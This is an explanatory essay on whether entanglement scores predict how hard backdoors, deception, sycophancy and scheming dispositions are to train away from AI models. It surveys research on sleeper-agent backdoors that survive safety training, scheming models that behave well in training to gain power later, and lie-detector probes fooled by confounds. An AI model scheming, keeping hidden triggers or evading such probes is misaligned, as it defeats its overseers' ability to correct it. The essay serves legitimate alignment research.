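# Testing entanglement measures against how hard AI behaviors are to remove and how fast they return

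## What entanglement means and why a measure of it must be tested

In neural network research, entanglement is the degree to which a behavior or body of knowledge shares representations, pathways or parameters with a model's other abilities. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Representations are the patterns of activity that an input produces inside the network, and a pathway is the chain of components that carries this activity to the output. If a model uses much the same weights and activity for biology and geography, the two subjects are entangled in that model. An entanglement score is any number computed to estimate the extent of this sharing.

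Interest in these scores comes from the conjecture that a behavior bound up with useful abilities should be hard to train away and should last through training aimed at other things. If so, developers could use a score taken beforehand to identify which behaviors to worry about. The direct tests so far mostly concern factual knowledge or images. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers, and *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) studied what small language models had learned about biology from Wikipedia. Both found that entanglement made removal more damaging. Neither tested a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many inputs, such as deceiving or flattering, so applying their results to dispositions is an inference.

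### Fine-tuning, unlearning and planted behaviors

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might, for instance, fine-tune a general model on its own customer-service conversations. This training may also change other traits, such as the model's habit of flattering users. It is untargeted with respect to those traits because the company did not intend to change them.

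Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or behavior from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which performance should stay the same. For example, if a man asks a company to remove his photographs from an image classifier, his photographs are the forget set and everyone else's are the retain set.

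Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases like this one, where the forget set is exact and success means producing a model indistinguishable from one retrained without it. Research on language models uses the word more loosely, for making a model drop a topic or a habit. Dispositions need the looser sense, since it is hard to list the documents from which a model learned to flatter. But their objection has merit. They describe a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. After "unlearning", the model may fail on the questions in that collection and still solve similar problems with skill it gained from the forbidden data.

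Suppression means that a behavior no longer appears but what produces it is still in the weights. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example in a small network. Training silenced one output, but a usable signal for it remained just below the threshold at which the output unit switches on. Restoring a single constant from an earlier copy of the network partly exposed the signal again. *Hidden not Deleted* does not claim that large language models work the same way.

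Two kinds of planted behavior serve as test cases. The first is a backdoor, a trained-in behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a chatbot might be polite until a message contains a certain code word, and abusive after that. Backdoors matter here because standard safety training failed to remove them in the Sleeper Agents experiments, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts. The second kind occurs in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad behavior to study it. The model organisms in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) include models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

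### From shared structure to durability

Entangled behaviors should last, the argument goes, because they share internal structure with abilities that people value. Later training keeps those abilities working, either because developers insist on it or because the training data keep exercising them. Protecting the abilities also protects the structure they share with the behavior, so the more structure a behavior shares, the longer it should last.

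Zhao and colleagues reason that if the data a model should forget and the data it should retain are intermixed inside the model, trying to erase the first will accidentally erase some of the second. A developer who sees useful abilities declining will probably stop before the unwanted behavior is fully removed.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied an example with a real disposition in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They separated two reasons a language model changes its answer: the user merely objects, or the user supplies evidence. They then trained models to stand firm against bare objections. On a fact-checking dataset, one Llama model gave way 32.9 percentage points less often under such pressure, but it also corrected its errors in response to evidence about 50 points less often. To explain such trade-offs, they looked inside the models and found that the neurons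 and attention heads (the components that move information between words) behind the two reactions overlapped substantially, as the hypothesis would lead us to expect. But on a dataset of questions about obscure people and things, the same training reduced yielding to objections by 41.9 points and improved the response to evidence. On the fact-checking data, training models both to resist bare objections and to respond to evidence largely removed the conflict. Overlap may create a risk of collateral damage, but whether the damage occurred depended heavily on the training data.

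### Would a schemer's goals survive?

Durability matters most in the debate about scheming. A scheming model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that it can gain power later, in service of goals its developers did not intend. It is an open question whether safety training would leave those goals in place. Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")* critically examines the usual argument that it would. The extreme version of that argument is that once a model is trying as hard as it can to earn reward, its goals stop changing, because they already direct its efforts in the best way and training can only improve its skill.

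Carlsmith doubts this because it requires goals and skills to be separable. If the same tastes, impulses and habits of attention underlie both, then training the skills will alter the goals too. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years, in return for a large sum to give away at the end, while a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce every well-laid brick. The altruist may well come to love bricks. Carlsmith also credits Katja Grace with the point that many different goals would motivate the same good behavior in training, so the training doesn't hold any one of them fixed and the goal may drift.

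The durability hypothesis and Carlsmith's objection both start from the premise that the disposition is entangled with capabilities. According to the hypothesis, this entanglement preserves the disposition, whereas according to the objection, it exposes the disposition to change.

A toy model helps to show when each would be right. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trained a small network on five tasks in turn and measured how much of the earlier tasks it forgot, on a scale where 0 is nothing and 1 is everything. In this model a feature is a direction in the network's activity that stands for one property of the input. When the tasks used entirely different features, forgetting was close to zero, because the new training put no pressure on the old features. When the tasks shared all their features, the result depended on what the new task did with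 them:

| How the new task used the shared features | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| In the same way as the old task | 0.21 |
| In the opposite way | 0.33 |
| Activated them but had no use for them | 0.36 |

Even the 0.21 overstates the loss, because a separate probe could still recover the old information almost intact. The features had grown stronger, and the old readout gave wrong results because it was set for weaker ones.

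This result counts against the simple hypothesis, because the behavior most likely to survive untargeted training was the one that shared nothing. Masip and colleagues note an exception, which is that weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights, can make unused features fade. Sharing is associated with preservation only if the later training uses the shared structure in the same way the behavior does. The network is tiny and its features are known in advance, so the numbers will not transfer to larger models, but it is sensible to apply the same condition to them.

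Evidence on safety training in language models fits the condition loosely. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights that belonged to safety alone. They took the directions along which safety training had moved a model most, and kept only the part of later fine-tuning updates that lay along them. Compared with the same amount of update along random directions, this part improved mathematics more when the updates came from mathematics problems, and increased harmfulness more when they came from harmful examples. They concluded that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning. Safety is also known to be fragile, and fine-tuning on harmless data can erode it. Yet *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness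 kept most of the safety they had gained. The same broad disposition eroded under some later training and lasted under other training, a difference that would be hard to predict with a score computed from the starting model alone.

A behavior also won't necessarily last just because it appears everywhere. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* merged its misaligned models with an unrelated harmless one and found that the broad misalignment disappeared before the narrow bad advice did.

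### Three things that "entangled" can mean

Researchers use "entanglement" to refer to shared representations, shared parameters or a shared response to training. Two bodies of data share representations when the activity they produce inside the network is intermingled, which is what Zhao and colleagues' score measures. They share parameters when the network uses the same weights for both. They share a response to training when training on one changes performance on the other, regardless of the network's internal layout.

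These forms of entanglement need not rise and fall together. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that in vision models, an image's content and style occupy separable subspaces of the activity, even though overlapping sets of neurons carry both. A measure based on shared neurons would therefore classify the two as entangled, while one based on directions of activity would classify them as separate. Similar representations do not guarantee similar computation either. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found mathematically that two-layer linear networks can match in representation but differ in function, and vice versa.

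Facts stored in separate parameters can also respond together to an edit. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's personal details in language models, and confined the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept to different weights, chosen at random before training. When they tuned one editing method, AlphaEdit, to forget more aggressively, the model's recall of both groups fell almost equally. This is probably because the facts were alike in form and the model used the same mechanisms to answer questions about them, since training on ordinary text had continued to update all the weights.

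Researchers usually estimate a shared response by comparing gradients. The gradient for a piece of data is the direction in which training on it would push the weights. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) ranked exam questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training by the strength of the conflict. A small Qwen model forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. Here a strong link made knowledge less durable because the gradients opposed each other. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) studied networks that had gone through grokking, a jump in performance on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. In these networks, the gradients for the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained were less aligned, and unlearning took fewer updates.

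A gradient shows how one step of training would change a model, so gradient measures should help predict the effects of the next few steps. This advantage deserves some suspicion because the measures may not predict the effects of thousands of steps, which is a harder test.

### How a score earns trust

Psychologists say that an entrance exam has predictive validity if its marks predict something measured separately, such as later grades. An entanglement score must likewise predict an outcome that is measured without using the score.

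Agreement between two scores doesn't show that either is right. Boglioni and colleagues make this point about methods for locating knowledge in a network. Two methods may pick out the same locations and both be wrong, so the researchers fixed the locations themselves before training began. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes a similar criticism of interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, where researchers often compare methods only with one another. Prediction can also decide between explanations that fit the known data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that may be responding to gender directly or using a person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those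 predictions can tell them apart.

A score can pass this test without measuring a cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found internal structures that predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even where the model did not rely on those structures to follow it. An entanglement score that was predictive but not causal would still be useful as a warning, but it would give a developer no reason to expect that reducing the entanglement would make the behavior easier to remove.

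A measure of entanglement could be used to forecast three outcomes. Removal difficulty is how much training, and how much loss of other abilities, it takes to bring a behavior below a fixed rate. Relearning speed is how quickly a removed behavior returns under further fine-tuning. Survival in new contexts is how often the behavior still appears on inputs unlike those used to remove it.

All of them are easier to measure for knowledge than for dispositions. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), another test confined to knowledge, compared a model's answers before and after unlearning and found more damage to retained items that lay closer to the forget set in representation space. Honesty can't be measured by such a simple comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores several dispositions, including deception and sycophancy, by whether an answer departs from a reference answer, and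 warns that a model that has only become worse at recalling the right fact will look more misaligned. It therefore flags any model whose general ability has dropped by more than five percentage points. This problem is worse for entanglement research, because the behaviors of most interest are those whose removal is expected to damage other abilities.

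## Computing an entanglement score before training starts

Researchers must compute a score meant to forecast the effects of training before that training starts. They have two main ways to do this. An overlap measure compares the model's internal activity on examples of the behavior with its activity on examples of abilities that might share structure with the behavior. A gradient measure compares the direction in which examples of the behavior would push the weights with the direction in which a sample of the planned training data would push them. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) take a less common approach in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, scoring each example by the pathway the model uses to process it.

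### Turning examples into points

The procedure of Wybitul and colleagues is a usable template for a language model. They sampled 1,024 examples from articles the model had not trained on, some about biology and some about other subjects. For each example, they recorded the model's final-layer activity, which is a list of 1,024 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). They averaged these lists over the tokens and scaled the result to length one, so each example became a single point and each subject a cloud of points. Zhao and colleagues used an image classifier, which produces one such list per image, so they did not need to average. They took the list from just before the layer that picks the class.

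Every step in this procedure can change the score. If the examples of the behavior are short chats and the examples of the abilities are long articles, the clouds may separate because of format alone, and the behavior will look less entangled than it is. To limit this, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) built 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait and matched the two sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax.

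The choice of layer matters because a network represents different things at different depths. There is no agreed rule for choosing a layer. Wybitul and colleagues used the last one, whereas *Persona Matters* (2026) took trait directions from about halfway through each model, where earlier work had found that adding a direction to the network's activity changes behavior most. An evaluator who tries every layer and keeps the one whose score best matches the outcome has fitted the score to the outcome, so it is safer to choose the layer beforehand or report the scores for all layers.

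The choice of tokens can matter even more. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) studied a Llama model that deceived either because it was instructed to or because the scenario gave it an incentive. For each setting, Luikham computed a direction for deception by subtracting the model's average activity on honest responses from its average on deceptive ones. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. When Luikham averaged over the tokens of the response, the cosine between the two settings was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. At the last token of the prompt, in the same layer, it was 0.05 and 0.01, so the two kinds of deception looked almost unrelated there.

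Averaging over tokens dilutes a behavior that occupies only one sentence of a long answer. Scaling each point to length one stops a few examples with very strong activity from dominating the score, but it also erases any real difference in strength. Two clouds of points that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin will then overlap.

Some scores also need centering, which means subtracting whatever all the examples have in common. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a case where this changed the conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of a Qwen model, each toward a different trait, and measured how each fine-tune shifted the model's average activity on neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between pairs of shifts were positive, which made every trait look entangled with every other. But the shifts shared a component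 that made up about half the length of each and seemed to come from fine-tuning itself. Once the researchers removed it, traits they expected to be opposites, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs.

This matters for scores built on cosines, such as the one in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025). They score each forget example separately, by the cosine between its point and the average of the retain set. A score per example is useful when a forget set is mixed. Contrary to the usual reading of such scores, they apply less forgetting effort to the more entangled examples, on the grounds that a model retrained without those examples would still get many of them right.

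### The Entanglement Score

Zhao and colleagues' score divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them. Let v be the average squared distance of the retain points from their own mean, and w the same quantity for the forget points. Let a be the distance from the retain mean to the overall mean of all the data, and b the distance from the forget mean to that overall mean. Then

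Entanglement Score = (v + w) / ½(a² + b²)

A high score means that the clouds are wide compared with the gap between their centers.

In a one-dimensional example, the retain points are 0 and 2 and the forget points are 5 and 7. The means are 1 and 6, and every point is 1 away from its set's mean, so v and w are both 1. The overall mean is 3.5, which is 2.5 from each set's mean, so the score is 2 / (½(6.25 + 6.25)), or 0.32. If the forget points move to 2 and 4, the sets touch. The spreads stay the same, but the forget mean becomes 3 and the overall mean becomes 2, which is 1 from each set's mean. The score rises to 2 / (½(1 + 1)), or 2.

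The overall mean depends on how many points each set has. Suppose the retain set contains a million copies of the points 0 and 2, while the forget set is still just 5 and 7. The overall mean is then almost exactly 1, the retain mean, so a is about 0 and b is about 5. The score is 2 / ½(0 + 25), or 0.16, which is half what it was before, even though the points are in the same positions.

| Forget points (retain points at 0 and 2) | Score with sets of equal size | Score with a vastly larger retain set |
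|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues' forget sets held 3,000 of 45,000 training images. At that ratio, the score is about 57 percent of what it would be if the same two clouds had equal numbers of points. Taking equal samples will therefore give quite a different score from using the full data, even for the same model.

High scores are also hard to interpret. A forget set drawn at random from the training data has nearly the same mean as the rest, so the denominator is mostly sampling error. The score is then roughly four times the number of forget examples, or about 12,000 for 3,000 images, whatever the model. Zhao and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by ranking images by their distance from the overall mean, with the most distant 3,000 forming the low-entanglement split. Their "high entanglement" split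 scored only about 1,600. When they instead split the same data by how strongly the model had memorized each image, the scores ran from about 14,700 to 32,800. At scores that high, the two means were probably barely distinguishable, and differences among the scores probably mean little.

Raw scores are thus not comparable across data splits or datasets. The low-entanglement split of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, scored 964, close to the 1,077 of the medium split of CIFAR-10. Wybitul and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the examples fixed and comparing models. They report the logarithm of the ratio of each model's score to a baseline model's score, so zero means no change from the baseline.

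### Two other distances between clouds

The Entanglement Score detects separation between the two sets only when their means differ. If the retain points are −3 and 3 and the forget points are −1 and 1, both means are 0 and the score is infinite, even though the sets occupy different places. Wybitul and colleagues therefore computed two further measures that compare the whole sets. Both rise as the sets separate, so a high value means low entanglement.

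Maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity function that is near 1 for two points close together and falls toward 0 as they move apart. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each cloud, then subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs with one point in each cloud. If the clouds have the same distribution, the result is about zero. The user must choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, because all points look alike if it falls too slowly and almost all look unrelated if it falls too quickly. Wybitul and colleagues summed five similarity functions of different widths to avoid depending on a single width.

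Sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. It is easy to compute on a line by sorting both sets, pairing the points in order, and averaging the squared distances between partners. For the retain points 0 and 2 and the forget points 5 and 7, each point moves 5, which gives 25. For the forget points 2 and 4, it gives 4. In many dimensions, the method projects both clouds onto lines in many random directions, does this calculation on each line, and averages the results. Wybitul and colleagues use 512 directions. For the points on which the Entanglement Score failed, with both means at 0, the distance is 4.

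Each measure reduces two clouds to a single number differently, so a result that appears in only one measure may be a product of its formula. In Wybitul and colleagues' six models, all three measures showed biology becoming more separate as the training meant to separate it increased. The agreement was weaker in Zhao and colleagues' data. They cross-checked their Entanglement Score with maximum mean discrepancy, which ranked the splits in the expected order on both datasets. But on CIFAR-100, the Entanglement Score quadrupled from the low split to the high one while the discrepancy fell by less than a tenth of one percent. Someone using only the discrepancy would have concluded that the three splits were equally entangled. One possible reason for the small change is a poorly chosen width for the similarity function.

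Because all three measures read the same points, a bad choice of examples or layer will mislead them together.

### The gradient measure

A gradient measure estimates how a particular course of training would affect the behavior. The loss on a set of examples falls as the model becomes more likely to produce them. Let B be the gradient of the loss on examples of the behavior, and T the gradient of the loss on the training data. Each gradient has one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. To reduce the training loss, one step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηT, where η is the step size.

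For a small change in the weights, the change in the behavior's loss is approximately the inner product of B with that change. (To get an inner product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Substituting the training step gives

change in the behavior's loss ≈ −η × (B · T)

*Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the terms left out are of order η², so halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter.

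Suppose a model has two weights, a step size of 0.01 and a behavior gradient B of (2, 1). If the training gradient is (3, −1), the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, and the behavior's loss falls by about 0.05, so the behavior becomes more likely even though nobody was training for it. If the training gradient is (−1, −1), the inner product is −3, the loss rises by about 0.03, and the behavior becomes less likely.

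The same quantity appears in research on which training examples are responsible for a model's predictions. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) calls examples that lower the loss on a test case "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the quantity to compare unlearning methods in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. A good method should have a clearly negative product with the forget set, so that performance on that set gets worse, and a product of zero or more with everything else.

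Overlap measures, such as the distance between clouds of activity, do not capture the sign. They can show that a behavior and an ability produce similar activity, but not whether training the ability will reinforce or erode the behavior. That difference affected how much Masip and colleagues' toy network forgot.

The size of the product is harder to interpret than its sign because it doubles if the training gradient doubles in length. Comparisons between datasets therefore usually use the cosine, which removes the effect of length. In the two-weight example, the cosines are 0.71 and −0.95. The opposing training data had the smaller effect per step only because its gradient was shorter.

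Even the sign of the score can mislead without a baseline. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the measure to a disposition. Fine-tuning on insecure code, like fine-tuning on bad medical advice, can make a model broadly misaligned, and Nadaf tested whether the first training step already pushes that way. Nadaf differentiated the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, measured in log probability. The cosine between this gradient and a training step on insecure code was positive, at 0.0192, but the cosine for a step on harmless chat was higher, at 0.0233. Every direction built from real text had a positive cosine. Only a paired comparison isolated the effect of interest. In 69 percent of the groups of test prompts, insecure code pushed harder toward misalignment than the same code labeled as teaching material. The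 difference was about 7 percent of the shared baseline.

Nadaf's calculation also had to account for the optimizer. Many developers train with Adam, whose first step moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to set each weight's direction. The inner product should therefore use the optimizer's actual step instead of the raw gradient.

The approximation holds only near the starting weights, because gradients change as the weights move. For example, a model could have a single weight w that starts at 0, with a behavior loss of (w − 1)² and a training loss of (w − 3)². The gradients at the start are −2 and −6. Their product is 12, which is positive, so the measure correctly indicates that training will reinforce the behavior at first. Once the weight passes 1, further training weakens the behavior, and when the weight reaches 3, the behavior's loss is 4, compared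 with 1 at the start.

A score of zero also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will leave safety intact. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning that starts at right angles to the weight directions safety depends on will still move into them because of the curvature of the training loss. Early in training, the damage then grows with at least the fourth power of training time, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. The proof assumes an idealized starting model, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a consistent result. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, a model still complied with 54 percent of harmful requests, compared with 83 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random ones.

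One remedy is to recompute the product as training proceeds. For this reason, Wang and colleagues define their measure separately for every step, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a version that adds up the products at saved checkpoints. Recomputing makes the estimate more accurate, but it requires the training run that the score was supposed to forecast.

### Choosing examples of a disposition

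Both kinds of measure need examples of the behavior, which are easy to find for a topic. Wikipedia's articles have topic labels, and Wybitul and colleagues took all those labeled biology. Deception has no similar labeled collection, so researchers usually create examples by prompting the model to show a trait and then to avoid it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) did this for 53 traits, subtracting the model's average activity on one set of responses from its average on the other.

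Safety training can stop a model from producing the positive examples that the contrast needs. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to act evil, it refused, so they had no positive examples and had to use a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model. Occasional refusals are harder to notice, and if they stay in the data, the score will partly describe refusal. *Persona Matters* guarded against this by keeping a response only if another model gave it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence.

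Style is a subtler problem. In one pair of prompts, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts formality by asking for a professional email about quarterly performance and a text to a friend about the same quarter. The responses will differ in formality, but also in genre, audience and probably length, so a direction computed from them could represent any of these differences.

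Deception has its own confounders. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on truth and lying. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activity. The test cases separated truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one set, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that had learned to recognize obedience to instructions would rate the wrong sum as more truthful. Other sets made the false answer more likely, or had the model play a character who privately believed it. Each probe failed at least one set. An entanglement score built from the same training examples would have the same problem, and might indicate that deception is entangled with useful abilities when the real overlap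 is with following instructions.

A partial solution is to hold the text constant. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gave the model the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and dropped the last five tokens so that the activity could not reveal whether the statement turned out true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design and ignores activity on the system prompt, since the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the answer.

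Nadaf also tested for leftover style. In four subject areas, the model read identical responses attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Nadaf built comparison sets that varied only style or only topic, with the same number and variety of descriptions. About 82 percent of the structure common to the reckless-versus-cautious contrasts lay outside the style structure, and about 90 percent outside the topic structure. So the contrast picked up more than style, although its overlap with style was far above chance.

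A drawback of constant text is that it captures how the model represents a speaker it has been told about, which may differ from how it represents its own tendency to deceive. Luikham's cosines of about 0.5 suggest that the two representations are related but not the same. Classifiers trained on instructed deception also transferred poorly when they had to name the type of deception, recognizing 16 percent of the fabrications that the model produced without instruction.

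Researchers may not even be able to tell which examples of deception are genuine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which aims to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be acting on reflex, and one told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues note that flattery is easier to label because an evaluator can identify it from the model's behavior without knowing its motives.

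The ability examples are also hard to choose, because the same answer can show both the disposition and the ability. If the behavior set consists of flattering comments on poems and the ability set consists of mathematics problems, the score will mostly measure how far poetry lies from mathematics. Using the same tasks in both sets and varying only the flattery avoids this error, but the variety of tasks then widens both clouds while the flattery moves their centers only slightly, so the Entanglement Score will be high almost by construction. A control such as Nadaf's helps by showing whether flattery scores higher than a harmless change of style on the same tasks.

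## Measuring how much training removes a behavior

Removal difficulty is the outcome most closely related to the durability hypothesis. It includes both the amount of training needed to remove the behavior and the other abilities the model loses in the process.

Counting the training steps until a behavior stops can mislead, because wrecking the model also stops the behavior. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of a well-known backdoor experiment, points out that anyone could trivially bring a backdoor's rate to zero this way. This is a serious problem for entanglement research because if a behavior is so entangled that it disappears only along with everything else, a few destructive steps will remove it, and a step count alone will rank it among the easiest to remove.

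### Fixing the terms of the test

Before training starts, an evaluator should choose the rate below which the behavior counts as removed, the training data, the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the budget (the most training the evaluator will try). During the run, the evaluator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and measures the behavior and several abilities on each one.

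The amount of training needed to remove a behavior can depend on the threshold for counting it as removed. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) studied a Llama model trained to obey instructions hidden in coded form in the user's message, and to deny this when asked. The model obeyed 81.8 percent of the time before fine-tuning on 500 examples of ordinary chat, and about 8 percent of the time afterward. Those 500 examples were enough to remove the behavior under a 10 percent threshold, but not under a 5 percent threshold.

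The spacing of checkpoints and the number of test prompts limit how precise the measurement can be. Basani and colleagues first measured the rate at 500 examples, so it could have crossed 10 percent at any point before that. If a behavior appears on none of 20 test prompts, the upper limit on its true rate is almost 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. With none in 100, the limit is about 3 percent.

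*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about the cut-offs it uses to classify backdoors in tool-using agents as erased, partly surviving, persistent or rerouted. A backdoor counts as persistent if its trigger still sets off its action more than 15 percent of the time when measured from saved transcripts, or more than 50 percent when measured by the test environment's own success checks. A backdoor that fires 30 percent of the time is therefore persistent by the first rule but partly surviving by the second. Publishing the rates along with the labels lets readers apply their own cut-off.

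The "rerouted" label covers cases where the old trigger sets off a new backdoor's action, which sometimes happened when Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor on top of the first. Someone counting only the original action would record a successful removal, although the trigger still worked. A model can also keep detecting the trigger after it stops performing the action. Huang and colleagues had trained each model to write a set phrase whenever it detected the trigger, and three models later trained to acknowledge the trigger and refuse still wrote the phrase every time.

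The grader also needs to stay fixed. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used other language models to judge transcripts and found that an earlier grader had flagged one kind of misconduct about twice as often as it should have. In another comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when they measured both in the same session.

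Their work also shows how to handle a behavior that the model would have shown anyway. They studied a Qwen model whose developers had trained it on a philosophy of impermanence to make it less self-interested. In simulated scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder or smuggle data out, the original model misbehaved 40 to 46 percent of the time, and the trained model about 10 percent. Further training cannot be expected to push the rate to zero or 100 percent, so a fixed threshold makes little sense. They instead report how much of the gap between the trained and original rates the further training closed. Most dispositions that matter, such as flattery, probably need this treatment, because a model will sometimes flatter people even if no one trained it to.

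The durability hypothesis is mainly about training on untargeted data, which for a backdoor means examples that don't contain the trigger. Methods that do target the behavior need untargeted training as a baseline. When Basani and colleagues fine-tuned their model for honesty, its obedience to hidden instructions fell to between 8 and 13 percent, but ordinary chat data had the same effect, so the drop doesn't show that training for honesty in particular helped.

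### The curve of behavior against capability

Each checkpoint gives two numbers, how often the behavior appears and how much ability the model has kept. The second is usually a percentage of the model's score before removal training, so it is informative only if the model worked before that training. Some of the backdoors Huang and colleagues planted fired every time, but the models containing them could complete only 0 to 8 percent of ordinary tasks, so keeping 90 percent of that ability would mean little.

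*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* (Xu, Prasanna and Westover, 2026) explains how to join these points into a curve. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and it is "off-model" when a different model wrote the example answers. Xu et al. measure ability with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

Suppose one checkpoint keeps 90 percent of its mathematics score and shows the behavior 20 percent of the time. A developer could send half of all queries to this checkpoint and half to the original model, which would keep 95 percent of the ability and show the behavior 60 percent of the time. On a plot of ability against behavior, mixtures of two models always lie on the straight line between them. Mixing the original model with a destroyed one, which has no ability and no bad behavior, gives a diagonal along which removing a tenth of the behavior also removes a tenth of the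 ability. A developer can reach any point on this diagonal without training, so it is the worst possible result for a removal method, and a behavior that stays on it is as durable as this measure can show.

To compare many behaviors, Xu and colleagues reduce each curve to the area under it, with removal on one axis and ability on the other. The area is 0.5 under the diagonal and 1 when removal causes no loss of ability. The example curve, which runs from the original model through the one checkpoint to the destroyed model, has an area of 0.85. The area is high because training removed most of the behavior with little loss of ability. But getting the rate down to 5 percent from that checkpoint would require sending three-quarters of queries to the destroyed model, leaving 22.5 percent of the original ability. A single area can't show where the loss becomes steep, so the curve itself belongs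 in the results.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two biases that make removal look easier than it is. First, the curve runs through the best checkpoints, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. Second, choosing checkpoints by their behavior rate uses information a real developer would lack, since nobody can measure a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A stricter evaluator could pick the checkpoint by a rule that ignores the behavior, such as the last one before the mathematics score falls by 10 percent, and then measure the behavior on new prompts.

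One test of ability is not enough. The Llama replication used MATH-500, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and IFEval (instructions about the exact form of an answer). When the researchers trained models to talk like pirates, IFEval scores fell more than the others, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word would repeat it in pirate speech. A developer who looked only at IFEval would overestimate the damage to the model's knowledge. A single test can also miss damage. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, training on another model's writing lowered scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, more than training on the model's own writing did, but MMLU scores showed no clear difference.

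A falling score can also have more than one cause. After de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights of the Qwen model on the philosophy data, it gave a final answer to only about 71 percent of the science questions, compared with about 98 percent for the original. Giving it more room to answer did not help. It also did worse than the original on the questions it did finish, so the missing answers accounted for only part of the drop.

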